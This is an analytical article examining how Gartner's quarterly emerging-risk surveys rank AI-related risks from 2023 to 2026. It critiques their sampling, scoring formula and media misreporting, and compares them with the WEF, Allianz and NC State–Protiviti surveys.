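# Gartner's Emerging Risk Surveys and Their Rankings of AI Attacks and AI Regulation

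## How the survey works and how the ranking is calculated

Gartner sells research and advice to corporate executives. Its Risk & Audit Practice serves internal auditors and the staff of enterprise risk management (ERM), the function that identifies, ranks and reports risks across a company. Every quarter, the practice asks a few hundred people in these roles which risks that have not yet fully materialised worry them most. It publishes the answers in the Quarterly Emerging Risk Report, which has a full edition for clients and a shortened one that anyone can download in return for their contact details. Gartner also announces the top five risks in a press release.

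The surveys cover risks of every kind, from inflation to extreme heat. They drew wide attention from mid-2023, when AI-related risks began to rank at or near the top. These included the mass availability of generative AI and, later, "AI-enhanced malicious attacks", Gartner's label for harmful acts by insiders or outsiders that AI tools for code, voice and images make easier or more effective. The meaning of a figure like "83%" or a phrase like "top emerging risk" depends on how Gartner draws up its list, whom it asks and how it combines the answers.

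For the second quarter of 2026 (2Q26), Gartner (2026) surveyed 316 people in April and May and published the results on 25 August, so the ranking was about three months old when it appeared. Gartner describes the respondents in the series as enterprise risk management (ERM) leaders, other risk professionals, auditors and senior executives. The page for its webinar *The Top 20 Emerging Risks, 2Q25* (2025) lists leaders in risk management, audit and "other assurance fields", where assurance means checking that a company's controls work. The press releases often call all the respondents "executives", and neither they nor the free editions give a count for each group, so a reader cannot tell how many are senior executives and how many are auditors.

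### What "emerging" leaves out

Gartner's *Emerging Risks Report 2Q24* (2024), the free edition for that quarter, defines an emerging risk as one whose effects a company has not yet substantially felt and whose course is highly uncertain because it is rapid, nonlinear or both. Gartner (2026) used much the same wording in May 2026. The download page for Gartner's *Quarterly Emerging Risk Report* contrasts emerging risks with enterprise risks, which companies understand well and manage from past experience, but it includes familiar threats that appear in a new context. AI-enhanced attacks qualify on that basis, but an ordinary data breach probably would not, even if it cost the company more than any risk on the list.

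The distinction puzzled clients of CEB, an advisory firm that ran a similar quarterly survey around 2015. Some asked why its list left out cybersecurity, which most companies counted among their top risks. Herd and a co-author replied, in effect, that cybersecurity had already emerged as a risk.

A risk can also leave Gartner's list by becoming too well known. In July 2019 Gartner (2019) reclassified the previous quarter's top risk, "accelerating privacy regulation", as an established risk after it had ranked in four earlier reports. One quarter later Gartner (2019) did the same with the next top risk, "pace of change". The free editions for 2Q23 and 2Q24 don't mention a four-report limit, but Gartner kept the principle. In late 2023 it said that dependence on a single cloud provider was "fast losing its 'emerging' status", in a release that BizTechReports reprinted as *Cloud Concentration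 Now a Significant Emerging Risk for Many Organizations* (2023).

### From the first list to the published 20

Gartner sets out its procedure in a short diagram, which is the same in the 2Q23, 2Q24 and 4Q24 editions. Its staff compile a list of candidate risks from client conversations and secondary research, then put it to respondents in the quarterly survey. They remove risks that respondents say have already emerged, would do little damage or matter little to their own companies, and those for which respondents say their companies are highly prepared. They also remove risks with "low time-to-impact". Gartner does not explain this phrase, but it presumably means risks that are a long way off, since Gartner's scoring ranks a risk higher the sooner respondents expect it. Finally, the staff add analysis and the views of other risk managers, and publish a report on 20 risks.

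Gartner does not disclose how unprepared or how worried respondents must be for a risk to stay on the list. It also doesn't make clear whether a risk that fails one of these tests is dropped from the current report or only from the next quarter's list. Either way, the published risks have already been filtered for low preparedness, so it is unsurprising that companies are unprepared for them.

The first step matters most for AI. Respondents choose from what Gartner offers them, and the offer changed a good deal in one year. Of the 20 risks in Gartner's *Emerging Risks Report 2Q23* (2023), exactly one had AI in its name: "mass generative AI availability", the risk that generative AI spreads faster than organisations can understand it. By 2Q24 there were five:

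- AI-enhanced malicious attacks
- AI-assisted misinformation, meaning false information that spreads with AI's help faster than an organisation can react
- AI intellectual property control
- misaligned AI ambition
- employee misuse of AI

The longer list may well reflect what clients told Gartner, since client conversations are one of its two sources. But the number of AI risks near the top also depends partly on how finely Gartner divides the subject. A respondent with one general worry about AI could tick only one box in 2023 but five in 2024.

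### What "frequency" measures

Gartner calls each percentage in the ranking a frequency, meaning the share of respondents who selected the risk as one of their top ten. Survey designers choose this cutoff, and the choice greatly affects the percentages. CEB's survey reported the share who placed a risk in their top five, so its percentages are not comparable with Gartner's.

Choosing a top ten from only 20 published risks is a generous threshold. If every respondent picks exactly ten, the 20 frequencies add up to 1,000% and average 50%, whatever the respondents think. On that assumption, the 66% for mass generative AI availability in 2Q23 is 16 points above the average, and the 83% for AI-enhanced malicious attacks in 2Q24 is 33 points above it. The 83% is still a strong result, but the 66% is much less striking than "two thirds of executives" makes it sound.

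The same arithmetic gives an average frequency of about 43% for the 15 risks below the top five in 2Q24. The top five had frequencies of 83%, 64%, 75%, 71% and 64%, which add up to 357% and leave 643% of the 1,000% total for the other 15. A risk left out of the press release could easily have been chosen by four in ten respondents.

The 50% baseline assumes that respondents pick exactly ten risks from a list of 20, which is the natural reading of "top ten" and "20 risks". The free edition does not state whether they may pick fewer, or whether the list they see is longer than the 20 in print. If they choose ten from 25, the baseline falls to 40%. It also falls if they may stop at six or seven, but it is certainly above zero.

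Gartner has not always ranked risks by the same measure. Its releases for 2Q23 and 4Q23 ordered them by frequency, but the timeline in its 2Q24 edition orders the 4Q23 risks by a combined risk score. The two orders differ slightly. In Gartner (2024), higher borrowing costs ranked fourth by frequency (53%) and overzealous cost cutting fifth (52%), but they swap places when ranked by score. Gartner (2024) headed its 2Q24 table "most commonly cited" but ordered it by risk score, so political polarization came third despite having the second-highest frequency.

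### The risk score

The risk score combines frequency with two ratings. The impact score is the respondents' average rating of how much the risk would hurt, and the time frame score is their average rating of how soon, with a lower number meaning sooner. In the notes to both free editions Gartner gives the formula:

risk score = cube root of (impact × inverse time frame × rescaled frequency)

The cube root of the product of three numbers is their geometric mean, a kind of average. Taking the cube root doesn't change the order, because the risk with the larger product also has the larger cube root. Because the three numbers are multiplied, a risk that fewer people select can overtake a more popular one if those who do select it rate it as more damaging or more imminent. This is how "soft ransomware targets" (systems that years of underinvestment have left vulnerable to ransomware) came second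 in 2Q24 with a frequency of only 64%. The score is still in use; Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire*, describes the 3Q26 ranking as a composite risk score built on 308 responses.

Two terms in the formula are vague. "Inverse" could mean one divided by the time frame score, or it could mean the rating scale is reversed, so that on a one-to-four scale, for example, a 1 becomes a 4. Gartner also does not say what range it rescales the frequency to. The free editions omit the end points of the two rating scales and leave unclear whether all respondents rate every risk or only those they have selected.

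The 2Q24 figures can be used to test the ranking calculation. The last two columns below are calculated from the published numbers, with the frequency unchanged. For AI-enhanced malicious attacks, the first of these columns is the cube root of (3.13 ÷ 1.59) × 0.83, which is 1.178.

| Published rank, 2Q24 | Impact | Time frame | Frequency | Score with 1 ÷ time frame | Score with 5 − time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
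| 1. AI-enhanced malicious attacks | 3.13 | 1.59 | 83% | 1.178 | 2.069 |
| 2. Soft ransomware targets | 3.01 | 1.60 | 64% | 1.064 | 1.871 |
| 3. Escalating political polarization | 2.55 | 1.74 | 75% | 1.032 | 1.841 |
| 4. Misaligned organizational talent profile | 2.80 | 2.21 | 71% | 0.965 | 1.770 |
| 5. AI-assisted misinformation | 2.57 | 1.79 | 64% | 0.972 | 1.741 |

Using one divided by the time frame swaps the fourth and fifth risks, putting AI-assisted misinformation slightly ahead of the talent risk. Rounding could just about account for this gap if almost all of the six figures involved had been rounded in the direction that favors the published order. Using five minus the time frame reproduces the published order exactly.

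That formula does not reproduce the ranking in an older table. Gartner (2022) published the same three measures in April 2022 for the top risks of 1Q22. "Postpandemic talent" ranked second, with an impact of 2.99, a time frame of 1.39 and a frequency of 74%. "Supply chain disruptions" ranked third, with 3.12, 1.36 and 72%. The geometric mean of impact, frequency and five minus the time frame is 1.999 for talent and 2.015 for supply chains, which would put supply chains ahead. Using one divided by the time frame instead also puts supply chains ahead, and rounding is not enough to explain either reversal.

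No method of inverting the time frame could produce the published order from these figures, because supply chain disruptions had the higher product of impact and frequency (2.246 against 2.213) and respondents also expected them sooner. Talent can rank above them only if rescaling frequency changes the order or if the 2022 formula was different. The April 2022 release includes the table but not the formula.

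Rescaling the frequencies could explain the 1Q22 order. Multiplying every frequency by the same number would not change the ranking, but subtracting the same number of points from each would favour the risks that people picked most often. Subtracting 35 points before multiplying, while keeping five minus the time frame, reproduces the 1Q22 order but wrongly puts polarization above soft ransomware in the 2Q24 table. The 4Q21 figures do not settle the matter. Both versions of the formula again reverse two risks, this time the first and second, in the table that Gartner (2022) published that February, but by so little that rounding could account for it.

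Gartner may not have made a mistake, since the rescaling may depend on each quarter's spread of answers, and the formula may have changed between 2022 and 2024. We can safely conclude only that outsiders cannot reproduce the score from what Gartner publishes. The three components are more useful to readers than the rank, because readers can at least see what each one measures.

### How many people, and which

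The 2Q23 survey, the first with generative AI near the top of the ranking, had 249 respondents, and the 2Q24 survey had 274. Those numbers are typical for the series, but the 2Q19 survey had 133 respondents and the 4Q23 survey had 347. In two successive quarters of 2025, the number rose from 184 (Gartner, 2025) to 367 (Gartner, 2026).

Even a perfectly random sample of this size would have considerable sampling error. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share and n is the number of respondents. For a share of 66% and 249 respondents, the margin is plus or minus 5.9 percentage points. For the 184 respondents in 3Q25, the margin for a frequency near 50% would be about 7 points.

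In the 2Q23 survey, Gartner (2023) ranked third-party viability (the risk that suppliers and partners fail) first with 67% and mass generative AI availability second with 66%. If all 249 people answered, the gap between these rounded percentages is one to four respondents, which is effectively a tie. Generative AI was the "second most-frequently named risk" among these 249 people, but we can't reliably infer from this how anyone else would rank the two risks. The 83% for AI-enhanced malicious attacks a year later is more reliable. Even with a margin of error of about 4.4 points, it is far above the 50% baseline.

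The rankings below first place are less secure. Under the version of the formula that fits the 2Q24 table, soft ransomware targets would have lost second place to polarization if their frequency had been 60% instead of 64%, a difference well inside the margin of error. Errors in the impact and time frame ratings could add to this uncertainty, but Gartner publishes only averages for those ratings, with no measure of spread.

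Respondents were also concentrated in the United States. In 2Q23, 151 of the 249 respondents, about 61%, were there. Another 25 were in Europe outside the United Kingdom, 20 in the United Kingdom, 19 in Australia and New Zealand, 17 in Canada and 9 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific. Because that last group was so small, Gartner listed its top three risks instead of five. In 2Q24, 157 of 274 respondents, or 57%, were in the United States, and 16 were in Asia and the Pacific outside Australia and New Zealand. Gartner showed no separate results for Mexico, Central and South America, the Middle East and Africa. Subtracting the other regions from the total leaves at most 13 respondents for all of them combined.

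As a result, the worldwide ranking is close to an American one. In 2Q24 the United States and the world had the same top five risks in the same order. Soft ransomware targets, second in both, did not make the top five in the United Kingdom or in the rest of Europe. AI-enhanced malicious attacks led in every region shown except Canada, where they came second. That agreement deserves some weight, but the samples are too small to read much into the finer regional differences. With 14 respondents in the United Kingdom, one person changing their mind moves a frequency by 7 points. By the end of 2024 such comparisons had become harder for non-clients to make, since the free 4Q24 edition of Gartner's *Quarterly Emerging Risk Report* lists the regional and sector views as available only to clients.

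The margins of error above also understate the survey's uncertainty, because they assume that Gartner drew its respondents at random from a defined population, and there is no sign that it did. The closest thing to a public account of recruitment is a line on an Australian page where Gartner credits "an extensive network of risk management and audit executives". From that line, a reader cannot tell whether the network consists of Gartner's clients, how many people were invited, how many declined, whether the same people answer every quarter, or whether Gartner weights the answers by region or industry. If people who already follow Gartner's research on AI are more likely to answer its survey, a larger sample would not correct that bias.

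## What the surveys found from 2023 to 2026

At least one AI-related risk ranked in Gartner's top five in each of the 14 surveys from 2Q23 to 3Q26, and an AI-related risk ranked first in seven of them. That count includes "information integrity", which is only partly about AI.

| Quarter | Respondents | Top risk | AI-related risks in the top five (rank, with frequency where published) |
|---|---|---|---|
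| 2Q23 | 249 | Third-party viability | 2. Mass generative AI availability (66%) |
| 3Q23 | 294 | Third-party viability | 3. Mass generative AI availability (68%) |
| 4Q23 | 347 | Mass generative AI availability | 1. Mass generative AI availability (76%) |
| 1Q24 | 345 | AI-enhanced malicious attacks | 1. AI-enhanced malicious attacks (80%); 2. AI-assisted misinformation (66%) |
| 2Q24 | 274 | AI-enhanced malicious attacks | 1. AI-enhanced malicious attacks (83%); 5. AI-assisted misinformation (64%) |
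| 3Q24 | 286 | AI-enhanced malicious attacks | 1. AI-enhanced malicious attacks |
| 4Q24 | not stated | IT vendor criticality | 2. AI-enhanced malicious code |
| 1Q25 | 266 | Unsettled regulatory and legal environment | 2. AI-enhanced malware; 5. Information governance-driven AI risks |
| 2Q25 | 223 | Escalating tariff and trade war | 4. Information governance-driven AI risks; 5. Shadow AI |
| 3Q25 | 184 | Low-growth economic environment | 2. Information governance-driven AI risks; 3. Shadow AI |
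| 4Q25 | 367 | Low-growth economic environment | 2. Information integrity; 4. Rogue agentic AI |
| 1Q26 | 337 | Information integrity | 1. Information integrity; 4. Agentic AI; 5. AI workforce preparedness gap |
| 2Q26 | 316 | AI discovery of cyber vulnerabilities | 1. AI discovery of cyber vulnerabilities (76%); 3. Agentic AI; 4. Information integrity; 5. AI workforce preparedness gap |
| 3Q26 | 308 | AI discovery of cyber vulnerabilities | 1. AI discovery of cyber vulnerabilities; 3. AI strategy miscalculation; 4. AI-driven competitive displacement; 5. AI workforce preparedness gap |

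The 2023 surveys ranked risks by how often respondents cited them. The 2Q24 and 3Q26 surveys ranked them by the risk score, which also reflects damage and timing. The other surveys since 2024 probably did too, although Gartner kept writing "most cited" in its releases until early 2026.

### Generative AI in 2023

Ran Xu, a research director at Gartner, attributed the 2Q23 result to the rapid growth in public use of generative AI and its wide range of possible uses. Gartner's discussion of the risk covered leaks of confidential data, infringement of other people's intellectual property, breaches of privacy law, and hackers' use of generative AI to produce malware and phishing messages. Several of these later became separate risks.

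In September 2023, Gartner (2023) found that the share choosing generative AI had risen to 68%, but it had slipped to third place, one point behind "evolving sociopolitical expectations". The timeline in Gartner's *Emerging Risks Report* (2024) for 2Q24 shows that generative AI stayed second by risk score. By November the share had reached 76%, and Gartner (2024) ranked the risk first.

The two-point rise between the first two surveys could easily be chance. The ten-point rise from May to November is less likely to be, since it exceeds the 95% margin of error of about 7 points for the difference between two random samples of these sizes. Concern about generative AI probably grew during 2023, at least among the kind of people who answer this survey.

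The risk was absent from the top five in 1Q24, and by 2Q24 it was no longer among the 20 published risks. Concern could not plausibly have fallen from 76% to nothing in half a year. Respondents may have said that the risk had already emerged, which is one of Gartner's grounds for removing a risk, or the staff may have replaced it with more specific risks. Gartner did not explain the change in its 1Q24 release.

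### Attacks and misinformation in 2024

Gartner (2024) announced in May that AI-enhanced malicious attacks and AI-assisted misinformation had taken the top two places in the first quarter of 2024. Gamika Takkar, another research director, pointed to the ease of use and quality of tools for generating voices and images. FutureCIO's *AI-enhanced malicious attacks, top emerging risk for enterprises* lists the frequencies as 80% and 66%.

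In 2Q24 the share choosing AI-enhanced attacks was 83%, a change well within sampling error. Misinformation's frequency only fell from 66% to 64%, but it dropped from second to fifth as other risks overtook it. Political polarization rose from 66% to 75%, and "misaligned organizational talent profile", a mismatch between a company's staff and its needs, rose from 60% to 71%. Soft ransomware targets, ranked fourth, had the same frequency as misinformation but a higher impact score.

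The 2Q24 release made such shifts difficult to follow because its "most commonly cited" table was ordered by risk score. Gartner also called polarization the "third most cited concern" in the text. It is uncertain which five risks respondents cited most, since a risk with a frequency above 64% could have missed the table if its impact score was low. CIR Magazine's *AI-enhanced cyber attack tops emerging enterprise risk rankings* reproduced the list and its caption, so its readers could not tell that the list was ordered by risk score.

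### The wrong list for 3Q24

Gartner (2024) published the 3Q24 results on 1 November 2024. AI-enhanced malicious attacks ranked first for the third consecutive quarter. The new top risks were "IT vendor criticality", meaning overreliance on large IT suppliers, and the unsettled regulatory and legal environment. Neither the text of the release nor Turner's *What Are The Top Emerging Risks For Enterprises in Q3?*, which reproduces most of it, gives percentages.

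Other outlets printed a different top five:

- MH&L's *AI Enhanced Malicious Attacks Are Top Emerging Risk* (2024) listed the four risks below AI attacks as misinformation (66%), polarization (66%), "Globally Consequential" (61%) and the talent risk (66%).
- Cybersecurity Dive gave the same four without percentages, calling one of them "globally consequential risk", and reported that four in five executives had named AI attacks as the top emerging risk.
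- Jackson (2024), in *AI-Assisted Attacks Top Cyber Threat for Third Consecutive Quarter, Gartner Finds*, gave the 80% figure and three of the four older risks, then added IT vendor criticality as a new entry.

These are the 1Q24 results. FutureCIO had reported the same five risks, with frequencies of 80%, 66%, 66%, 61% and 60%. Only MH&L's 66% for the talent risk differs, probably because of a copying error. The truncated label should read "globally consequential elections".

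The old list cannot be the 3Q24 result, because it omits both risks that Gartner described as new. Gartner also wrote that two of the top five were technology risks and two were political. The old list fits that count, which may be why nobody caught the mistake, but Gartner identified the two political risks as regulation and elections. Cybersecurity Dive seems to have tried to reconcile the two versions, since its article presents misinformation and polarization as the new risks, although both had been in the top five for the previous two quarters.

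Insurance Edge's *Gartner Report Looks at AI-Powered Cyber Attacks* has a table that does match the text. It ranks AI-enhanced attacks first, followed by IT vendor criticality, the unsettled regulatory environment, globally consequential elections and the talent risk. Gartner (2025) confirmed that the regulatory risk was third in 3Q24. However, the table's 2Q24 column wrongly puts elections fourth and the talent risk fifth, which were their 1Q24 ranks. In 2Q24 the talent risk was fourth and elections were outside the top five.

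Gartner itself most likely sent out or posted the 1Q24 table with the new release. Three outlets made the same mistake within days of one another, and two of them left the word "elections" out of the same label, which suggests a shared source. The stray 1Q24 ranks in the other table also suggest that someone at Gartner was working from the older file. The web address of the 3Q24 release contains the date of the 1Q24 release, so Gartner's staff may have built the new page from the old one. This last clue is weak because other Gartner web addresses are misdated too. For example, the address of its July 2025 release on 2Q25 contains a date in July 2024.

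Gartner may not have made the mistake, since one outlet could have found the old table online and others could have copied it. The Insurance Edge table could be a correction or an earlier draft, as its credit line is dated October 2024 and Gartner's own is dated November. The true frequency for AI-enhanced attacks in 3Q24 can't be determined from any of these versions. The 80% figure cited for that quarter comes from a survey taken about half a year earlier.

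Apart from the error about the quarter, 80% is the share of executives who put AI attacks among their top ten risks, but Cybersecurity Dive and Jackson both reported it as the share who considered them the top risk. The five frequencies published for 1Q24 add up to 333%, which would be impossible if each respondent had named a single top risk. Gartner has not published how many respondents would have put AI attacks first, and the number could be far below 80%.

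### From "attacks" to "malware"

The label that had led the ranking for three quarters was gone by the end of 2024. *Top five emerging risks for assurance leaders in 2025*, by the accounting and advisory firm Schneider Downs, lists IT vendor criticality first in 4Q24 and "AI-enhanced malicious code" second. The firm noted that none of the top five risks named in 1Q24 was still in the top five by 4Q24, but also that malicious code looked like an evolution of the earlier attack risk.

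In 1Q25 Gartner renamed the risk again, to "AI-enhanced malware". Each version was narrower than the last. The earlier 2024 version covered acts by insiders and outsiders using AI tools for code, voice and images. The 4Q24 version covered AI-generated malicious code. The 1Q25 version, according to CIR Magazine's *Compliance volatility emerges as chief risk for 2025*, covered generative AI enabling malware to modify and mutate its own code.

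A respondent who mainly feared a cloned voice asking the finance department to transfer money could choose the 2024 risk but had little reason to choose the 2025 one. The fall from first to second is therefore almost no evidence that companies had become less worried about AI attacks. In 2Q25 the malware risk left the top five, and Gartner did not say whether respondents had chosen other risks or its staff had removed it.

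### Where AI regulation appears

No published top five from 2023 onward includes a risk called "AI regulation." The full list of 20 risks for 2Q24 is public, and none of its five AI risks is about regulation, so respondents could not have chosen AI regulation that quarter.

The early entry closest to AI regulation is "personal data regulatory fragmentation", which ranked fifth in 3Q23 with 59%. The name refers to differing rules on personal data. These apply to AI systems that process such data, but also to other users of it, such as payroll departments.

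The second candidate, the unsettled regulatory and legal environment, ranked third in 3Q24 and 4Q24 and first in 1Q25. Gartner defined this risk as rising compliance complexity or costs as regulators' authority changes after court decisions and elections. When it entered the top five, Zachary Ginsburg of Gartner attributed it to the coming US election and Supreme Court decisions on federal agencies' power to make and enforce rules, but did not mention AI rules.

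Gartner brought AI into its explanation in April 2025, when it wrote that governments' divergent approaches to AI regulation were "adding to the complexity" that elections had created. It advised companies to assess four policy areas, and "evolving AI regulation" was one item in one of them, alongside industry rules, tax policy and federal spending. The top risk of 1Q25 therefore included AI regulation, but the survey does not distinguish respondents worried about AI law from those worried about tax, so it would be wrong to report that AI regulation was companies' leading emerging risk.

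The regulatory risk dropped out of the top five the next quarter. The definitions of several later AI risks mention compliance, mostly in reference to companies breaking existing rules. The exception is in the 1Q26 release, where Gartner named "uncertain AI transparency requirements" as one cause of information integrity risk.

### Trade, growth and AI governance in 2025

Gartner (2025) ranked an escalating tariff and trade war first in 2Q25. This too was partly a new name for an earlier risk, "tariff and trade policy uncertainty." That risk was fourth in 1Q25, going by the order in CIR Magazine and in Lawyers Weekly's *Top emerging risks from Q1 in 2025*, although Help Net Security's *What's keeping risk leaders up at night?* puts it third.

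The fourth- and fifth-ranked risks both concerned companies' own use of AI. "Information governance-driven AI risks" arise when weak policies let unintended data into AI models, causing wrong results or privacy failures. "Shadow AI" is employees' use of AI tools that their company has not authorised.

In 3Q25 the two AI risks rose to second and third, behind a low-growth economy. Gartner described this as "mounting concern" about AI, but the ranking alone does not support that. Tariffs and, apparently, weak consumer spending had ranked above the two AI risks in 2Q25, and neither was in the 3Q25 top five, which Insurance Edge's *Gartner Report Looks at Low Economic Growth & Tariffs* (2025) lists in full. With those two gone, both AI risks would have climbed two places without any change in their scores. Trade also remained a concern, as the definition of low growth began with global trade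 tensions and "deglobalization" entered in fifth place.

Low growth stayed first in 4Q25, when Gartner (2026) surveyed 367 people, twice as many as the quarter before. Both governance risks were no longer in the top five. Accounting Times' *Risk leaders concerned about low economic growth for second straight quarter* (2026) lists two AI-related risks, information integrity in second place and "rogue agentic AI" in fourth. Agentic AI systems take actions on their own, and the risk is that those actions conflict with a company's policies, its goals or the law.

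### Information integrity and software flaws in 2026

Information integrity rose to first in 1Q26, again after the risk above it had dropped out. Gartner announced that executives no longer saw that risk, the low-growth environment, as an emerging one. Information integrity is only partly about AI. Marks (2026), in *AI & Information Integrity Emerge as Top Enterprise Risks*, quotes a definition that covers unreliable public datasets, AI-generated content and the politicisation of data. The article's summary counts two of the top five risks as directly about AI, while Gartner counted three "AI and tech concerns". Gartner had also dropped the word "rogue" from the name of the agentic AI risk, although the definition was practically the same.

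AI discovery of cyber vulnerabilities ranked first in the 2Q26 survey, its first appearance in the report. This is the risk that attackers use AI to find and exploit software flaws faster than companies can fix them. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery scores the highest impact of 20 emerging risks* gives a frequency of 76%, ranging from 70% in the Middle East and Africa to 78% in Europe and in the Asia-Pacific region. The frequency was 78% in banking, financial services and insurance and 74% elsewhere. These numbers fit the overall 76% only if at least a quarter of the respondents worked in finance, and they fit best if about half did.

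Respondents gave the risk the highest impact score of all 20 and also ranked it first for preparedness. Companies rate their own preparedness, and the top rating requires only that they are actively discussing the risk and have steps in place. Gartner says it removes risks for which companies are highly prepared, so this one might have been a candidate for removal, but it stayed in the survey and was first again in 3Q26.

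Its time frame score was 1.92 on a scale of bands, where 1 is less than a year and 2 is one to two years. The average suggests a time somewhere in the second band, though Help Net Security took it to mean just under two years. AI-enhanced attacks scored 1.59 on the same bands in 2Q24, so respondents in 2024 expected their leading AI risk to hit sooner than respondents in 2026 did.

HRD's *What are the top emerging risks for businesses today?* counts four of the top five risks in 2Q26 as AI risks, including information integrity. The exception was geopolitical energy supply shocks, in second place. AI's larger share of the list only partly explains this. At least seven of the 20 risks that quarter concerned AI, compared with five in 2Q24. If seven is the full number, a random draw of five risks would typically include one or two about AI, well below four.

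Gartner (2026) announced the 3Q26 results on 2 November and headlined two new AI-related risks. "AI strategy miscalculation" entered third and "AI-driven competitive displacement" fourth, while agentic AI and information integrity left the top five. The first two places were unchanged. According to *Gartner warns of new AI-related risks* (Gibson, 2026), miscalculation means investing too aggressively, choosing unsuitable uses or moving before the organisation is ready. Displacement, as Pogorelec describes it, is nearly the opposite danger, in which a company whose AI projects never get past the pilot stage loses customers to rivals that use AI better.

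Neither worry was as new as the headline implied. Displacement was already on the 2Q26 list, among the risks respondents said had the most business upside, so it was new only to the top five. Miscalculation was a new label, but the 2Q24 list included "misaligned AI ambition", and the opportunity Gartner suggested there was to align AI strategy with specific business objectives. That risk scored in the bottom half of the 20 in 2024.

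## How the rankings compare with other surveys and recorded incidents

By early 2026, several surveys besides Gartner's had also found AI high among the worries of people who run companies. Other large surveys ranked it from second to thirtieth, however, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions rather than in the respondents.

### Other surveys ask other questions

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) surveys academics, officials, business leaders and civil society groups. It counts a risk as global only if it would harm a significant share of the world's GDP, population or natural resources, so its respondents were not thinking about any one company. The *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026) is closer to Gartner's subject because it asks about business risks. Its publisher, Allianz Commercial, insures large businesses and polls its customers, brokers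 and its own underwriters and claims staff. *Executive Perspectives on Top Risks and Opportunities* (2026), by NC State University's ERM Initiative and the consulting firm Protiviti, surveys board members and senior executives.

| Survey | Fieldwork and respondents | What respondents do | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | August–September 2025; 1,302 | Pick the one risk of 33 most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, then rate all 33 for severity from 1 to 7 | Adverse outcomes of AI: 8th for 2026 (4%), 30th over two years, 5th over ten |
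| Allianz Commercial | October–November 2025; 3,338 | Name up to three risks | Artificial intelligence: 2nd (32%) |
| NC State University's ERM Initiative | September–October 2025; 1,540 | Rate 28 risks from 1 to 5 for impact over two to three years | New risks from implementing AI: 6th (average 3.04) |

The Forum's figures are the clearest case of a question affecting a rank, because the same respondents placed AI both eighth and thirtieth. The eighth place came from a question about likelihood, for which each respondent picked one risk, and the thirtieth came from average ratings of severity over two years. AI took eighth place with only 4% of the answers, or about 50 people. A risk that alarms a few dozen people and leaves the rest indifferent will rank high when each person picks one risk, but low when everyone's ratings are averaged. The World Economic Forum took the low two-year rank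 to mean that respondents saw AI's harms as distant, or counted them under other risks such as misinformation, which ranked second over the same period.

A change in question format can also make concern appear to collapse. In January 2024, 53% of the Forum's experts thought AI-generated misinformation was likely to cause a global crisis that year, second to extreme weather at 66%, according to *Misinformation Becomes Top Global Risk* (O'Dwyer's, 2024). Two years later the share for misinformation was 7%. The two 2024 figures add up to 119%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one risk, whereas in the 2026 edition they could choose only one. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the drop about whether concern fell.

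Allianz's 32% for AI can't be compared directly with the 83% that Gartner reported for AI-enhanced attacks in 2Q24, because Allianz's respondents could name only three risks. The published shares add up to about 274%, so the average respondent named about 2.7 risks, and the 20 listed risks averaged just under 14% each. AI's 32% was more than twice that average. Gartner's 83% was about 1.7 times its 50% baseline, but the highest possible ratio with that baseline is two.

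AI's rise in the Allianz survey, from tenth place and 10% a year earlier, coincided with a change in the category's name. In 2025 the category was called "New technologies", with AI as an example. The new name probably drew some extra votes, but it is unlikely to have tripled the share by itself. The AI category also excludes most of what Gartner's respondents feared in 2024. Allianz counts all cybercrime under "cyber incidents", which ranked first with 42%, while its examples for AI are implementation problems, liability and misinformation.

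Allianz Commercial's ranking history lists AI, or new technologies, in 12th place in 2024. If that edition followed the usual autumn schedule, Allianz collected its answers at about the time Gartner's 4Q23 respondents ranked generative AI first. The two results are compatible because Allianz's ranking also included fire, natural catastrophes and ordinary cybercrime, all of which Gartner's procedure would screen out as risks that have already emerged.

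The NC State–Protiviti ratings are so close that their order means little. The risks in third to sixth place scored 3.06, 3.05, 3.05 and 3.04, so a few hundredths of a point more would have put AI third. Cyber threats, at 3.39, were clearly ahead. Comparing years is also hard because the survey changed. The 2024 edition used a ten-point scale and a one-year horizon. *Executive Perspectives on Top Risks for the Near- and Long-Term* (2025), by NC State University's ERM Initiative and Protiviti, switched to a five-point scale and a horizon of two to three years, and added AI-related risks to the list. Before that, AI appeared only as an example within broader items, such as one on new skills in short supply.

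This survey breaks down its results by job, which Gartner's free editions do not. Regulatory change and fragmentation, which includes AI rules along with privacy and environmental reporting, ranked eighth overall. Chief risk officers and chief audit executives both ranked it second, while chief executives and chief operating officers ranked it outside their top five. Gartner recruits heavily from risk and audit, so the high ranks of its "unsettled regulatory and legal environment" in late 2024 and early 2025 may partly reflect who answered.

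The Institute of Internal Auditors surveys people very similar to Gartner's respondents. Its *New Report Reveals Digital Disruption and Climate Change as Fastest Growing Risks* reports that 39% ranked digital disruption among their top five risks, placing it fourth, while 75% thought AI had created new risks, especially in cybersecurity. Respondents can agree that AI adds to risk without rejecting any other concern, but support is much lower when they have to leave out another risk to rank one in their top five.

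### Agreement and shared news

By 2026, AI was rising on at least one measure in each of these surveys. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the respondents had formed their views independently, because they read much of the same news and there is good evidence that news affects their answers.

*Executive Perspectives on Top Risks for 2024 and a Decade Later* (2023), by NC State University's ERM Initiative and Protiviti, surveyed executives in September and October 2023, before and after the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October. No risk for the coming year averaged 6 or more out of 10 among those who answered before the attack, but four did among those who answered afterwards: economic conditions, cyber threats, attracting talent and third-party risks. The rating for geopolitical risk ten years ahead rose from 5.35 to 6.06. These were different people, and late responders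 may differ from early ones in other ways. Still, the attack probably made executives more pessimistic in general, since it is hard to see why a war in the Middle East would change a company's prospects of hiring staff in the United States.

News coverage, including coverage of other surveys, may also influence survey rankings. The Forum's misinformation ranking received wide coverage in January 2024, and AI-assisted misinformation entered Gartner's top five in that quarter's survey. In 2026, HRD noted that AI discovery of cyber vulnerabilities reached first place after reports of AI-driven attacks around the world, and that energy supply shocks jumped to second after conflict in the Middle East. It is reasonable for risk managers to respond to events, but when several surveys agree, they may reflect the same news rather than provide independent evidence.

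### What investigators saw in 2024

Although AI-enhanced attacks topped Gartner's ranking, Cybersecurity Dive reported that researchers had not identified any AI-engineered attack campaigns. Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer at Mandiant Consulting, Google's incident response business, had told journalists earlier in 2024 that he saw no evidence of attackers using AI in this way yet, but was sure it would happen. His colleague John Hultquist said the main concern was attackers using AI to deceive people and overcome language barriers.

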